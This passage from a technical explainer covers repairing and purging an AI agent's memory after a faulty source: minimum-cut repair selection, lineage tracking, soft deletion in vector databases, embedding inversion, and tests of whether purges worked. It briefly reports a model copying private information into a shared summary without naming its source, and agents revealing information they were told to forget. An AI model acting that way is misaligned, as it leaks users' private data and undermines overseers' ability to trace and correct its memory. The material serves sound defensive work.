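To choose, the company gives each withdrawn item i a value v(i) and a repair cost c(i). It also sets a number λ, the value that one unit of cost has to bring in. The net value of repairing an item is then:

net(i) = v(i) − λ × c(i)

The task is to find the set of items with the highest total net value. If the set contains an item, it must also contain every withdrawn item that item depends on.

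Suppose the shop sets λ to 0.3 and makes these estimates:

| Item | Value | Cost | Needs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, Monday's summary | 1 | 4 | – | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
| w, weekly reflection | 3 | 2 | r | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 |
| n, note about Lee | 1 | 5 | r | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

If the shop judged r by itself, it would not rebuild it, because r costs slightly more than it is worth. But w needs r, so w couldn't come back either, and the shop would lose a net value of 2.4 to save 0.2. The condition allows five choices:

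| Rebuild | Total net value |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| r | −0.2 |
| r and w | 2.2 |
| r and n | −0.7 |
| r, w and n | 1.7 |

The best choice is r and w. With 40 items there are more than a trillion possible sets, so a program can't simply try them all. Mine planners have the same problem, since a block of ore may only be worth digging out together with the worthless rock above it. Zhao and colleagues use a solution that mathematicians have known since the 1970s, which turns the choice into a network of pipes between a start and an end:

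- A pipe runs from the start to each item with a positive net value, and its capacity is that value. Here there is one, from the start to w, with capacity 2.4.
- A pipe runs from each item with a negative net value to the end, and its capacity is the size of the loss. The pipe from r has capacity 0.2 and the one from n has 0.5.
- A pipe with unlimited capacity runs from each item to the items it needs, so from w to r and from n to r.

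A *cut* is a set of pipes whose removal stops all flow from the start to the end, and a *minimum cut* is the one with the smallest total capacity. In the shop's network, water can only flow from the start through w and r to the end. The pipe into w has capacity 2.4, the pipe from w to r is unlimited, and the pipe out of r has capacity 0.2. The minimum cut is the pipe out of r. Removing it leaves w and r connected to the start, so those are the items to rebuild. Their total net value is 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, as in the table.

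This works because each cut pipe stands for a loss, either from giving up a worthwhile item (a pipe from the start) or from including an item that is a net loss (a pipe to the end). The unlimited pipes rule out any choice that keeps w without r. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut quickly even in large networks.

The shop should rebuild all three items if λ is below 0.2, only r and w if λ is between 0.2 and about 0.67, and nothing if λ is higher.

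The choice of what to rebuild also depends on the estimates of value and cost. Chu, who once ran an adapted version of this selection rule, notes that the method takes both as fixed inputs. A company can estimate costs from past model calls, but the value of a reflection is mostly a guess. In the example, that guess can be quite far off without changing the decision, because rebuilding r and w is worthwhile as long as w is worth more than 0.8. The estimate for n has a different problem. Since s2 supports the old text of n, the shop could restore that text at almost no cost, and n would no longer need r.

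### How much comes back

Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, on two public collections. ToolBench covers the use of software tools, and MemoryArena has tasks that build on each other over several sessions. After a source became invalid, the existing systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items usable. On MemoryArena, at least 93% of the agent's later actions with these systems relied on invalid information.

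MemoRepair left no affected items in use. Its design guarantees this when the lineage is complete, because the software withdraws everything the lineage reaches and returns only new versions that have passed the check. The experiment shows that the program works as designed. Chu makes the same point about the hospital test, where no method listed a withdrawn medicine. The six other systems have no step for withdrawing derived items, so the comparison mainly measures what happens without one.

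The amount that MemoRepair could restore is more informative. On ToolBench, it restored 91.1% to 94.3% of what the researchers recovered by trying to repair everything, at 57% to 66% of the cost. The table shows the restored items as a share of all affected items.

| Event | Restored, ToolBench | Restored, MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Correction | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Migration | 36.5% | 17.0% |

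On MemoryArena, only about one in twenty affected items was restored after a deletion. On ToolBench, most affected items could not be rebuilt in a form that passed the check. Even trying to repair all of them can have restored only about a quarter, so the selection rule isn't the main reason for the low figures there. When tasks build on each other, deleting an early source may leave little to rebuild from.

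These results look much worse than those of Ameur and colleagues, who fully restored their answer scores by rewriting summaries. However, their summaries covered long conversations in which nearly all the messages survived, and they scored answers rather than counting restored items. The shop's situation is closer to theirs because s2 and s3 still exist.

Corrections restored twice as much as deletions on ToolBench and more than six times as much on MemoryArena. Unlike a deletion, a correction supplies a new value to rebuild from, which is another reason to store the 30-day rule before the rebuild starts.

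### Facts, summaries and actions

MemoRepair chooses a repair mode for each item, but it only repairs memory. The shop's agent may also have paid refunds because of s1. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such actions in the lineage. Its software manages a memory that several agents share. A new record starts as a draft, and other agents normally can't rely on it until it passes checks of its source, dates and conflicts with existing records. While a draft is unchecked, the software blocks irreversible actions, such as paying a refund.

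When someone revokes a record, MemTX follows the lineage and treats each derived record according to its type:

| Type of record | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Belief, meaning a single fact | revokes it permanently |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | quarantines it until someone rebuilds it from surviving sources |
| Tool action that can be reversed | logs that someone has to compensate for it |
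| Tool action that can't be reversed | logs it as an effect that has escaped |

These differences make sense because a summary usually contains some sound information, software can recompute an index entry from clean text, and no change to the memory will undo a payment. In the shop's case, MemTX would quarantine r and w and record the refund on day 60 as an escaped effect. It would also permanently revoke the note n, because n states a single fact, even though s2 still supports it. The agent would have to write n again.

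MemTX only logs the compensation and leaves the rebuilding to the agent. In two of the hardest test cases, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but the agent did not rebuild the final fact within the step limit.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases, 60 with a trap and 30 without, using five language models. It handled 75.6% to 95.6% of the cases correctly, depending on the model, and beat all eight competing methods on four of the five models. On GPT-5.5, it scored 75.6%, statistically tied with the 77.8% of a competing method to which the researchers had added cascading revocation. They then used the resulting memories in 24 refund episodes. MemTX led to no wrong irreversible actions with any model, while the other methods led to such actions in 12.5% to 50% of episodes. Because the researchers wrote the cases around the failures that MemTX should prevent, the size of its lead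 is weak evidence of how it would compare in ordinary use.

In these tests, MemTX handled about 11 percentage points fewer cases correctly when it did not follow the lineage. Treating record types differently did not affect the scores, since revoking every derived record gave the same result in every case. But without the types, the company loses the log of actions to compensate for. That log may be the most useful part of the system for a shop that has to find out which customers it paid by mistake.

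The researchers also had a computer check about 5.5 million possible states of the system, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions. It found no active record that still descended from a revoked one. An earlier check had found a bug where cancelling a transaction failed to withdraw some of its descendants, so even software written to withdraw every descendant can miss some.

### When lineage links are missing

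All of this assumes that the lineage is complete. Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption by removing a random share of the links before MemoRepair started:

| Links removed | Affected items still in use | Expected with 19 links per item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

Losing one link in a hundred left more than one affected item in six in use. The last column gives a simple way to understand this. Suppose the software can reach an item only through a chain of k links, and each link is missing with probability p. It then misses the item with probability

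share missed = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 19, the formula comes close to all four measurements. Real lineage has branches as well as chains, so 19 is only a rough equivalent. The formula still explains why small gaps do so much damage.

Links near the fault matter most, because losing one can also hide everything further along the chain.

In practice, links don't go missing at random. In one group of MemTX's harder cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods failed all of these cases with every model. The cause was clearest with GPT-5.5, which copied the information without declaring its source, so the software had no link to follow. This is a strong argument for the sound rule, which doesn't rely on the model to name its sources.

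*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* raises the related objection that MemoRepair and MemTX need declared dependencies and a report of which record failed, and an ordinary conversation provides neither. A company that has traced a fault to a bad release may have the report but not the dependencies.

A model can reconstruct some of the links between memories. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which looks for pairs of memories that share a task, a time or a person, or are connected by words such as "because". For each pair, a language model judges whether one memory would still hold if the other turned out to be wrong. In 50 cases written for the test, the search found 62.5% of the true links.

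StateGraph still missed only 10.8% of the memories it should have withdrawn, compared with 44.1% for Mem0, although Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest it should have done much worse. Many of the links in the test led to memories that stayed valid, so missing them did no harm, and most of the chains were only one or two steps long. The test was also small, and the researchers no longer know how many times they ran each system. StateGraph looks useful for old memories without lineage, but a company shouldn't rely on it where it could have recorded the lineage.

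### Links to things the agent never read

Even an accurate record of what the agent read can be too incomplete to guide a repair. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) gave agents 120 planning tasks in purchasing, scheduling and resource allocation. Each plan averaged about 15 decisions. The facts then changed four times, and after each change the agent had to update the plan, which counted as correct only if every decision was right.

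In a purchasing task, for example, an agent might check supplier A, find it suitable, and never look at B and C. When A later becomes unsuitable, the lineage correctly identifies the decision to change but contains nothing about the alternatives. The shop could have this problem too. An agent that found s1 in its memory had no reason to open the shop's policy page, so the lineage of r doesn't include it. A rebuild that reuses only the recorded parents of r would never find the right limit on that page.

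Retinraj also deliberately damaged the lineage in 30 of the tasks. With the lineage as the model had extracted it, 88.3% of the updated plans were correct for GPT-6 Luna and 70.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Removing about 30% of the links brought both to zero. When the software followed only direct links, both were 9.2%. Adding false links did no measurable harm to the plans, although the agents had to review over 60% more decisions. A company that isn't sure whether one memory influenced another should therefore record the link.

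### Whether selective repair saves enough

Retinraj counted all the work each method required, including making the first plan and extracting the lineage. The table compares these totals with the work of recomputing every decision after every change.

| Method | Correct plans, Luna | Correct plans, Sol | Cost, Luna | Cost, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
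| Follow lineage extracted by the model | 87.6% | 73.3% | 97% | 90% |
| Follow correct lineage, supplied free | 98.0% | 100% | 58% | 56% |

Selective repair saved over 40% compared with recomputing everything when the correct lineage was already available. When the model had to extract the lineage, most of the saving disappeared and the plans got worse. Showing the model a list of all available records, without their contents, helped Sol reach 100% on 60 new tasks, but the saving was then only about 4%. Luna got only 84.8% right with the list, against 99.6% when it recomputed everything. These tasks had explicit rules and short records, so recomputing everything takes little compute.

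Chu's hospital test had similar results. For the repair step alone, repairing only the affected memories used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding all of them. Over the whole job, including the first extraction and the later questions, it used about a quarter fewer tokens.

Software that already logs each prompt needs little extra work to track lineage, so its saving should be closer to the 40% than to the 4%. The saving also grows with the size of the memory. A company with a million memories, only 500 of them in the closure, would never consider rebuilding the full million.

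Repeating more steps within the closure isn't necessarily safer. When Wang and colleagues removed the planning step from their rollback repair, the software repeated every affected step instead of only those that lead to the final answer. The share of cases fixed fell from 85.3% to 71.3%, the rate at which the failure came back rose from 26.6% to 43.0%, and model calls per case rose from 5.7 to 9.2. That version also skipped the check for other support, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

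The shop should rebuild r, w and n in order and skip the minimum cut, because estimating their values would take longer than rewriting all three. The calculation becomes worthwhile when a closure contains thousands of items, or when a person has to approve each new text. Even then, a company can put off rebuilding the items outside the chosen set, as long as it keeps them withdrawn and retains their sources.

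## Whether hiding a vector from search is enough

When the shop replaces r, w and n with clean texts, it also has to deal with the old embeddings. Many vector databases respond to a delete request by hiding the embedding from searches, and they free the disk space later or not at all. This *soft deletion* keeps the old texts out of the agent's prompt as long as nothing restores the hidden entries, but the data is still readable.

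### Why a corrected text needs a new embedding

An embedding represents a whole passage, so the shop can't cut the false limit out of the embedding of r. It has to correct the text and run the encoder again. One embedding can also cover more than a single note. By default, the vector database Weaviate joins all the text fields of an object before computing its embedding, according to *Vector index* in its documentation. A false limit in one field then affects the vector of the whole object.

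If the shop edits the text but keeps the old vector, searches still treat the entry as if it had the old text. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for refund periods and one for contacting Lee. The old summary r has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and its replacement r′, which no longer states a limit, has (0.28, 0.96). A question about refund periods has the vector (1, 0) and a question about Lee (0, 1). All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarities are simple to calculate:

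| Question | Similarity with the old vector | Similarity with the new vector |
|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return shoes? | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| How should we contact Lee? | 0.60 | 0.96 |

If r′ kept the old vector, the agent would find r′ when a customer asks about the refund period and might miss it when it needs Lee's preference. The agent wouldn't read the 90-day limit, because the prompt contains the new text, but r′ could displace the correction c from the search results.

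An old vector does less harm if the correction only changes a number. The embeddings of the 90-day and 30-day rules should be close, so a search would still find the corrected text for the right questions.

Microsoft's *Manage index lifecycle and embedding updates* describes two ways to keep embeddings consistent with their text. An application can update both in one transaction, which makes each edit slower and requires the encoder to be available during the edit. Or it can mark the entry as outdated and let a background job compute new embeddings in batches. After a purge, an application that uses batches should exclude each corrected entry from searches until its new embedding is ready.

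### How a graph index finds similar texts

In a small store, the database can compare the question with every vector. AWS's *Running pgvector in production on Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL* recommends this for tables of roughly 10,000 to 50,000 vectors (the pgvector extension adds vector search to PostgreSQL databases). Larger stores usually need an index that skips most of the comparisons, and a common one is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World).

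HNSW links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours, which turns the store into a graph. The bottom layer contains every vector. Each higher layer contains a random selection from the layer below, with links that cover longer distances. A search works as follows:

1. It starts at a fixed entry point in the top layer.
2. It moves to whichever linked vector is closest to the question, and repeats this until no linked vector is closer.
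3. It drops to the same vector in the layer below and continues from there.
4. In the bottom layer, it follows several promising paths at once and returns the best vectors it has found.

The search is fast because it looks at only a small part of the graph, but it can only reach a vector that some path leads to. Suppose a search for a question about returning shoes goes from a note on delivery times to the faulty summary r, and from r to the correction c. If the database removed r and its links, and no other path led to c, the search would miss c, which holds the correct limit and should replace r.

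To remove r properly, the software has to find every vector that links to r and give those vectors new links. The links run in one direction, so r's own list doesn't show which vectors link to it. *MERIT* (2026) explains that some methods look for these vectors with extra searches and miss some of them. The leftover links waste computation in later searches and make the results less complete. Marking r as deleted is almost instant by comparison. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) says deletion is much harder than insertion and relies heavily on rules of thumb.

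*Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) found that some vectors become unreachable after many deletions and insertions. The texts behind those vectors are still in the database, but the agent can't find them by meaning.

### How long hidden vectors stay on disk

Database makers document soft deletion, but their clean-up schedules differ. Qdrant's *Optimizer* describes a database that divides its data into segments and rebuilds them in the background. Microsoft gives a typical clean-up time for Azure AI Search. Microsoft (2025) also describes an exception, Azure Cosmos DB, which deletes the vector as part of the user's request. Microsoft had to adapt the index to work without the deleted vector.

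| Database | What a delete request does | When clean-up happens |
|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | marks the entry | when the database rebuilds the segment, for example once more than 20% of its entries are marked |
| Weaviate | adds a deletion record, or tombstone | in regular cycles, by default every 300 seconds |
| Azure AI Search | marks the document and skips it in searches | typically within 24 to 72 hours |
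| PostgreSQL | leaves the old version of the row | when the VACUUM command runs, by default after changes to 20% of the rows |
| Azure Cosmos DB | deletes the vector itself | the index adapts afterwards |

A small purge can therefore leave vectors in place for a long time. If a Qdrant segment holds 100,000 entries and the clean-up threshold is 20%, the shop's four old vectors will stay there until about 20,000 entries have been deleted or Qdrant rebuilds the segment for another reason.

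Computing a new embedding can also leave the old one in storage. Azure AI Search handles an update as a deletion followed by an insertion, and PostgreSQL writes a new version of the row. After the shop corrects r, the old vector may still exist, although searches no longer return it.

### What someone could recover from the files

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested how much somebody who can read the database files can learn from hidden vectors. They stored the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles in each of three systems and treated 500 of them as deleted.

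ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, no longer returned the deleted entries through its normal interface, but all 500 vectors were still in its files, practically unchanged. FAISS, a search library, also kept all 500. The FAISS index tested has no delete function, so that result shows a missing feature rather than a failed deletion.

The evidence for Weaviate is much weaker. The researchers couldn't extract its vectors, but disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, so they inferred that the vectors remained. Weaviate's regular clean-up may not have freed the space yet. A reply in the forum thread *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate* explains that the space isn't freed immediately, even after the database has cleared all its tombstones.

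Chakraborttii and colleagues tested what the vectors revealed by using an existing model that turns embeddings back into approximate text. On the Wikipedia articles, the overlap between the reconstructed and original wording averaged 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a rough paraphrase at best. When they added so much random noise that the vectors no longer resembled the originals, the overlap was still about 0.07, so part of it comes from ordinary phrases that would fit almost any article.

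Names and places are a better measure of what leaked. From 98 biographies of living people, the model recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. From 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered 49.9% of the surnames and 28.0% of the diagnoses, but no dates of birth or medical record numbers. It recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes until the researchers trained it on medical text. It also recovered very little from embeddings made by OpenAI's encoder, because it was built for a different encoder. The amount that leaks depends heavily on the text and the tools, and better tools could later recover more from the same files.

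### What hidden vectors do to live searches

A hidden vector usually stays in the graph, so searches still pass through it even though they don't return it. Chakraborttii and colleagues measured the effect on search time in a FAISS index with 1,000 vectors, 50 of which they treated as deleted. Searches took 34.8 microseconds before and after soft deletion and 33.3 after real removal, a 4.3% difference that no customer would notice.

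The lists of results changed more. In 95% of searches, the nearest entries after soft deletion differed from those after real removal. But the researchers had placed every test question right beside a deleted vector, where the difference should be greatest, so we can infer little from the figure about ordinary questions. It is relevant to the questions that matter after a purge, since customers will keep asking about refunds.

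Hiding entries can also leave the agent with too few results. AWS describes this problem for filtered searches, such as one limited to memories with the status "active". If the index picks the five nearest memories and the filter then removes three withdrawn ones, the agent gets two, even if other sound memories would have been useful. Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can keep searching until it has enough results or reaches a set limit, and AWS recommends turning this on for most production systems.

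### Deleting the encryption key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors of deleted entries and then destroying the key. In their test, this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and the model recovered no personal details afterwards.

The method has three weaknesses. First, the vectors are unencrypted until the deletion, so anyone who copied the files earlier can still read them. Linera, Ameur and colleagues' encrypted memory system, avoids this by encrypting embeddings from the start. Second, the key must be fully erased, but the researchers found that an ordinary delete in SQLite, a widely used small database, left key data in unused parts of the file. Third, the encrypted vectors stay in the graph as meaningless numbers. Searches then found 90.4% of the true ten nearest entries, so the database still needs its links repaired or a clean-up.

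### Misleading the agent or exposing the data

None of this encryption is necessary for the wrong refund rule, because the 90-day limit isn't secret and the shop just wants its agent to stop reading it. If every search reliably skips s1, r, w and n, their vectors can stay on disk until the next clean-up. A design page for Milvus, another vector database, says its delete function is likewise meant to keep entries out of search results.

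It's different if the bad release stored one customer's address in another customer's memory. The agent must stop using the address, but the shop may also have to make sure that nobody can recover it. If so, the shop has to clean up the files, deal with the backups and check that the database has removed the vector, since a search can come back empty before any of this is done.

### How a hidden vector comes back

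Even for the refund rule, hiding works only while the entries are hidden in every copy of the data. A backup from before the purge contains s1, r, w and n without deletion marks. If the shop restores that backup after a database failure, the agent will find them again. The shop should therefore keep a list of purged entries outside the database and apply it to every restored copy before the agent can search it. A backup also defeats deletion for privacy. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered as much text from a snapshot as from the original files.

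Rebuilding an index usually helps. In Qdrant, for example, every rebuild drops the entries marked as deleted. Recomputing embeddings from stored texts is riskier. When a company changes its encoder, Microsoft recommends adding a second column for the new embeddings and filling it in batches, with a sample command that selects every row that has no new embedding yet. If the shop had removed only the old embedding of r and left the text in the table, this job would make r searchable again. The shop needs to put the withdrawal mark on the text itself and have every such job check it.

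Large databases also keep several copies of the data, or replicas, on different machines. If one machine is offline during the purge, it still has r when it returns. The database must then work out whether the other machines deleted r or never received it. Weaviate's *Consistency* lists three settings for this:

- With no automatic resolution, Weaviate may copy the deleted entry back to the machines that lack it.
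- With "delete on conflict", the deletion always wins.
- With time-based resolution, the default since version 1.36, the latest operation wins.

The default handles a machine that was offline, but it can fail if a background job is still running. Suppose the agent began updating r before the purge and saves it under the same identifier a minute after. The save is newer than the deletion, so r returns on every machine. The shop should stop such jobs before purging. It can also have Weaviate wait for all three replicas to confirm the deletion, instead of the default majority of two.

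### When a neighbour supplies the deleted fact

Removing a vector completely does not stop the search from returning the next nearest one. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, measured how often this brings back a deleted fact. They used a small, 382-million-parameter language model trained to look up facts in a database instead of memorising them. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C."

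The researchers asked about each fact with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the lookup switched off. Comparing the last two shows whether a surviving answer comes from the database or from the model's weights. They deleted all known aliases of a fact along with it. Over 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights in only 0.11% of cases. The database supplied it more often:

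| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Facts in one standard form | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Facts plus similar ones with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Facts plus related ones with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the last database, deleting the fact that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States left an entry that named the city as the seat of the country's government. The search returned that entry, and the model still gave the deleted answer.

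The percentages after deletion look small partly because the model often failed even before the fact was deleted. In the last database, it answered about a third of the questions correctly before the deletion and about a seventh afterwards, so deletion removed only around 60% of its correct answers, compared with over 98% in the original database.

The test also made such returns more likely. The software returned the nearest entry even when none was similar enough to the question. The databases the researchers built had only about 100 to 240 facts each, while the original has 54.6 million. An agent should have less trouble if its search can return no results when no entry is similar enough.

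Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting everything within a certain distance of the unwanted fact. For the shop, that could remove the correct 30-day rule, which is probably one of the nearest neighbours of s1. They also suggest a safer method, in which the database stores each fact once and makes other wordings point to that record, so that one deletion covers them all. This works for short facts but not for a summary that mentions refunds in passing.

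A near neighbour can also produce a new error. In one of their examples, deleting the capital led the model to answer "New York City", because the database still listed it as the largest city. If the shop deletes s1 without storing a correction, a question about refund periods may bring up the refund on day 25, and the agent could mistake 25 days for the limit. If the shop stores the correction c, the nearest entry should be the right one.

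### Embedding a few texts again or rebuilding the index

Computing new embeddings and rebuilding the index fix different problems. A rebuild normally reuses the stored vectors, so if r′ still has the old vector of r, the new graph will also put it in the wrong place. New embeddings correct the positions of the texts but add more dead entries to the graph.

The shop needs four new embeddings, one each for r′, w′, n′ and the correction c. It should hide the four old entries before adding the new ones. Even a larger company with 500 affected memories out of a million would need only 500 short encoder calls, and the hidden entries would make up 0.05% of the graph.

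A full rebuild takes much more storage and time. Microsoft estimates that a million embeddings of 1,536 numbers take up about 6 gigabytes and that an HNSW index adds 1.5 to 2 times as much, or 9 to 12 gigabytes. PostgreSQL can build the new index while the old one stays in use, but the company then needs room for both. AWS advises allowing hours to build a large index. Searches can also slow down. In a test by Qdrant, the median search took 780 milliseconds while the database was building its graph under load and 4.3 milliseconds once the graph was finished.

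A rebuild becomes worthwhile when a purge removes a large share of the entries or when searches start to miss valid memories. AWS notes that deletions and updates gradually degrade an HNSW index in PostgreSQL and recommends scheduled rebuilds, so a company can often wait for the next one. But if the company has to make personal data unreadable, it can't wait that long and may need to force a clean-up after a single deletion.

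Dividing the store into partitions reduces this work, because a company can rebuild one partition's index without touching the others. If the shop keeps each week's memories in a separate partition, a release that was faulty for three days affects one or two partitions, plus any that hold later memories derived from the fault.

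## How to test whether a purge worked

Once the shop has replaced the old texts and their embeddings, it has to find out whether its agent still follows the 90-day rule. It can search the memory for "90 days". A hit may be something the purge missed, but it may also be harmless, such as a 90-day warranty or the customer's message that the shop kept as evidence. An empty result proves little, because the agent may have written "three months" instead or left out a correct rule.

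Better tests measure what the agent does. The table lists six tests from weakest to strongest. The stronger ones take more work, so a company can start with the weakest and go back to the repair as soon as a test fails.

| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the store for the faulty words | exact copies | paraphrases |
| Ask one direct question | a fault the agent states when asked | a fault that only another question brings out |
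| Ask several differently worded questions | information the agent holds back at first | answers that appear only now and then |
| Repeat each question many times | occasional wrong answers | influence the agent never puts into words |
| Have the agent make a choice | unstated influence | faults that need the original circumstances |
| Run the failed task again on the cleaned store | a return of the original failure | failures in other tasks |

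### One question, six questions and a choice

Yao and colleagues, who developed selective replay, audited several ways of making an agent forget. They first gave the agent one ordinary task, such as booking an appointment near the user's home, and looked for the unwanted information in its answer, tool calls and new memories. In a second audit, they gave the agent six differently worded requests and counted a leak if any of them revealed the information. In a third, they tested whether the agent still acted on a preference the user had withdrawn.

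| What the researchers did | Leaks, one task | Leaks, six requests | Avoided the rejected provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted the memory record | 86–100% | – | 100% |
| Told the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Removed the source text only | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Removed the exact words everywhere | 0% | – | 100% |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 32% |
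| Restarted without the information | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the record changed nothing, because the session was still open and its answers, summaries and plans still contained the information. Telling the agent to forget appeared to work perfectly in one collection, but only because the task there never required the information. When the researchers asked the agent what it had been told to forget, it revealed the information in 87% to 100% of sessions. They also tried asking it to list what it knew, to think first, or to complete a sentence.

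Repeating a question helped less in this study. In one collection, the instruction to forget leaked in 72% of sessions with a single answer, 70% with five random samples (from a smaller set of sessions), and 100% with six wordings. Repetition is still useful for rare errors. If the agent gives a wrong answer with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in k independent attempts is

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − p)^k

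An error that occurs one time in ten has a 10% chance of appearing in a single attempt, a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five attempts, and a 96% chance in thirty.

In the choice audit, the agent had to choose between two similar providers, one of which the user had earlier ruled out. The researchers ran 30 episodes with the providers in both orders. After they removed the source text, the agent still avoided the rejected provider in 80% of cases. No agent mentioned the old preference, so a text search would have passed every answer.

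That figure should be compared with the last row of the table, where an agent that had never seen the preference still avoided the provider in 32% of cases. The preference therefore accounts for 48 of the 80 percentage points. Without this baseline, a tester might assume that an unaffected agent picks each provider half the time. An agent that avoided the provider in 50% of cases would then look clean, even though the old preference still added 18 points.

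Yao and colleagues took the same precaution with their questions, putting each one to the restarted agent and dropping any that produced false alarms. The same check ruled out using a language model as the judge, because it reported leaks in 34% of cases where the agent had never seen the information.

Removing words worked better when the list included the provider's name. With the name removed from every text, including the agent's own summaries, the agent avoided that provider in 35% of cases, close to the baseline. This method requires someone to know all the relevant words in advance. Removing only the source text left no leaks if the agent had not yet written anything from it, but leaks rose to between 33% and 97% as answers, plans and summaries built up. A test on a new store with no derived memories is therefore too easy to pass.

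### Reinsertion and later recall

*AfterDeleteBench* compares each agent with one that never saw the deleted secret. It also separates three events that a simple leak test would combine: the agent reveals the secret, the software saves that answer as a new memory, and the agent reveals the secret again in a new session.

Saleh and colleagues tried a filter that recognised the exact secret and blocked every attempt to save it again. In a new session, the agent still gave the secret in 68% of cases, because the filter had not removed the old summary from memory.

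Saving an answer that reveals the secret can make the model more likely to reveal it again. In 76 cases where Qwen2.5-7B had revealed the secret, it did so again in a new session 64 times when the software saved nothing and all 76 times when the software saved the answer. Two other models showed no consistent effect. In an agent built on Mem0, which stores the agent's own statements, a wrong answer during a test could put the fault back into memory, so the shop should run its tests on a copy.

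The researchers could question their agents with seven wordings and up to ten attempts, but 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first attempt. This differs from the result for Yao's forget instruction, probably because nobody had told these agents to keep quiet. Varied wording should matter most when a company has suppressed a fact instead of removing it.

Saleh and colleagues also found that a faulty scoring program can make a purge look successful. Two models scored zero because the prompt specified one answer format and the program checked for another. Their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. In a separate test, memory held only two of a secret's three parts. No model produced the whole secret, but each known part appeared in at least 66% of the replies. A tester should keep the full replies and also check them for partial answers.

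### What the agent's own search hides

An agent can fail a question about purged content because its search missed relevant memories that are still stored. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much surviving information such failures hide. They wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that imply each secret only in combination. After deleting the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, they asked a model about the secret twice, first using the memory system's normal search and then giving the same model all the surviving items connected to the secret.

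Let Nat be the share of correct answers through the normal search and Res the share with the surviving items supplied directly. The part that the normal search hides is

hidden share = (Res − Nat) / Res

In one system, the model answered 17.3% of the questions when it used the search and 98.7% when it was given the memory items directly, so a test through the search would miss 82% of what could still be recovered from memory. Across all five systems and four models, the rate with the items given directly was between 85% and 99%.

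Zhang and colleagues designed their secrets to be deducible from other messages, and a refund rule probably leaves fewer clues. The shop can still use their method by putting every surviving memory about returns into the prompt and asking the agent for the limit. If it answers 90 days, the memory store still contains something that a differently worded question could bring up later. A large memory requires several prompts.

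Customers of a commercial assistant can't check the whole store after a purge, because they don't have access to all of it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika by talking to them as invented users. The memory visible to users showed about 20% less on average than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five assistants still revealed some of the deleted information.

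The invented users had unusual personal details, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. Refund limits are easier to guess, so an agent could name 90 days without having read s1. If the shop rehearses a purge before it has a real fault, it should plant an odd limit, such as 83 days.

### Running the failed task again

The most direct test is to load the cleaned memory into a fresh agent and repeat the task that went wrong. This tests the search, the agent's plan and its tool calls together. A correct answer right after the repair isn't enough, because the failure can return when the agent uses the cleaned memory again, as it sometimes did after rollback repair.

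The test has to recreate the circumstances of the failure. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and corrupted memories on ten models and included faults that have no effect until a particular kind of task comes up. Even with clean memories, the models gave the expected answer in only 91% to 97% of cases, so a few wrong answers after a purge don't prove that the purge failed.

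The refund fault also shows only in some cases. Both limits let a customer return shoes on day 20 and rule out a return on day 100, so only purchases between 31 and 90 days old show which limit the agent is using.

Testing an agent on later tasks can reveal damage that questions about the original fault would miss. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents repeatedly learned new skills from their own past work. Removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing all the skills derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

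### Measuring what the purge destroyed

An agent with an empty memory would pass every leak test, so a company also has to measure what it lost. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, uses a score called recovery-completeness (RC). Its parts run from 0 to 1: eradication (ER) measures how much of the fault is gone, utility retention (UR) how much useful memory remains, and re-emergence resistance (RR) how well the fault stays away afterwards. The score is

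RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

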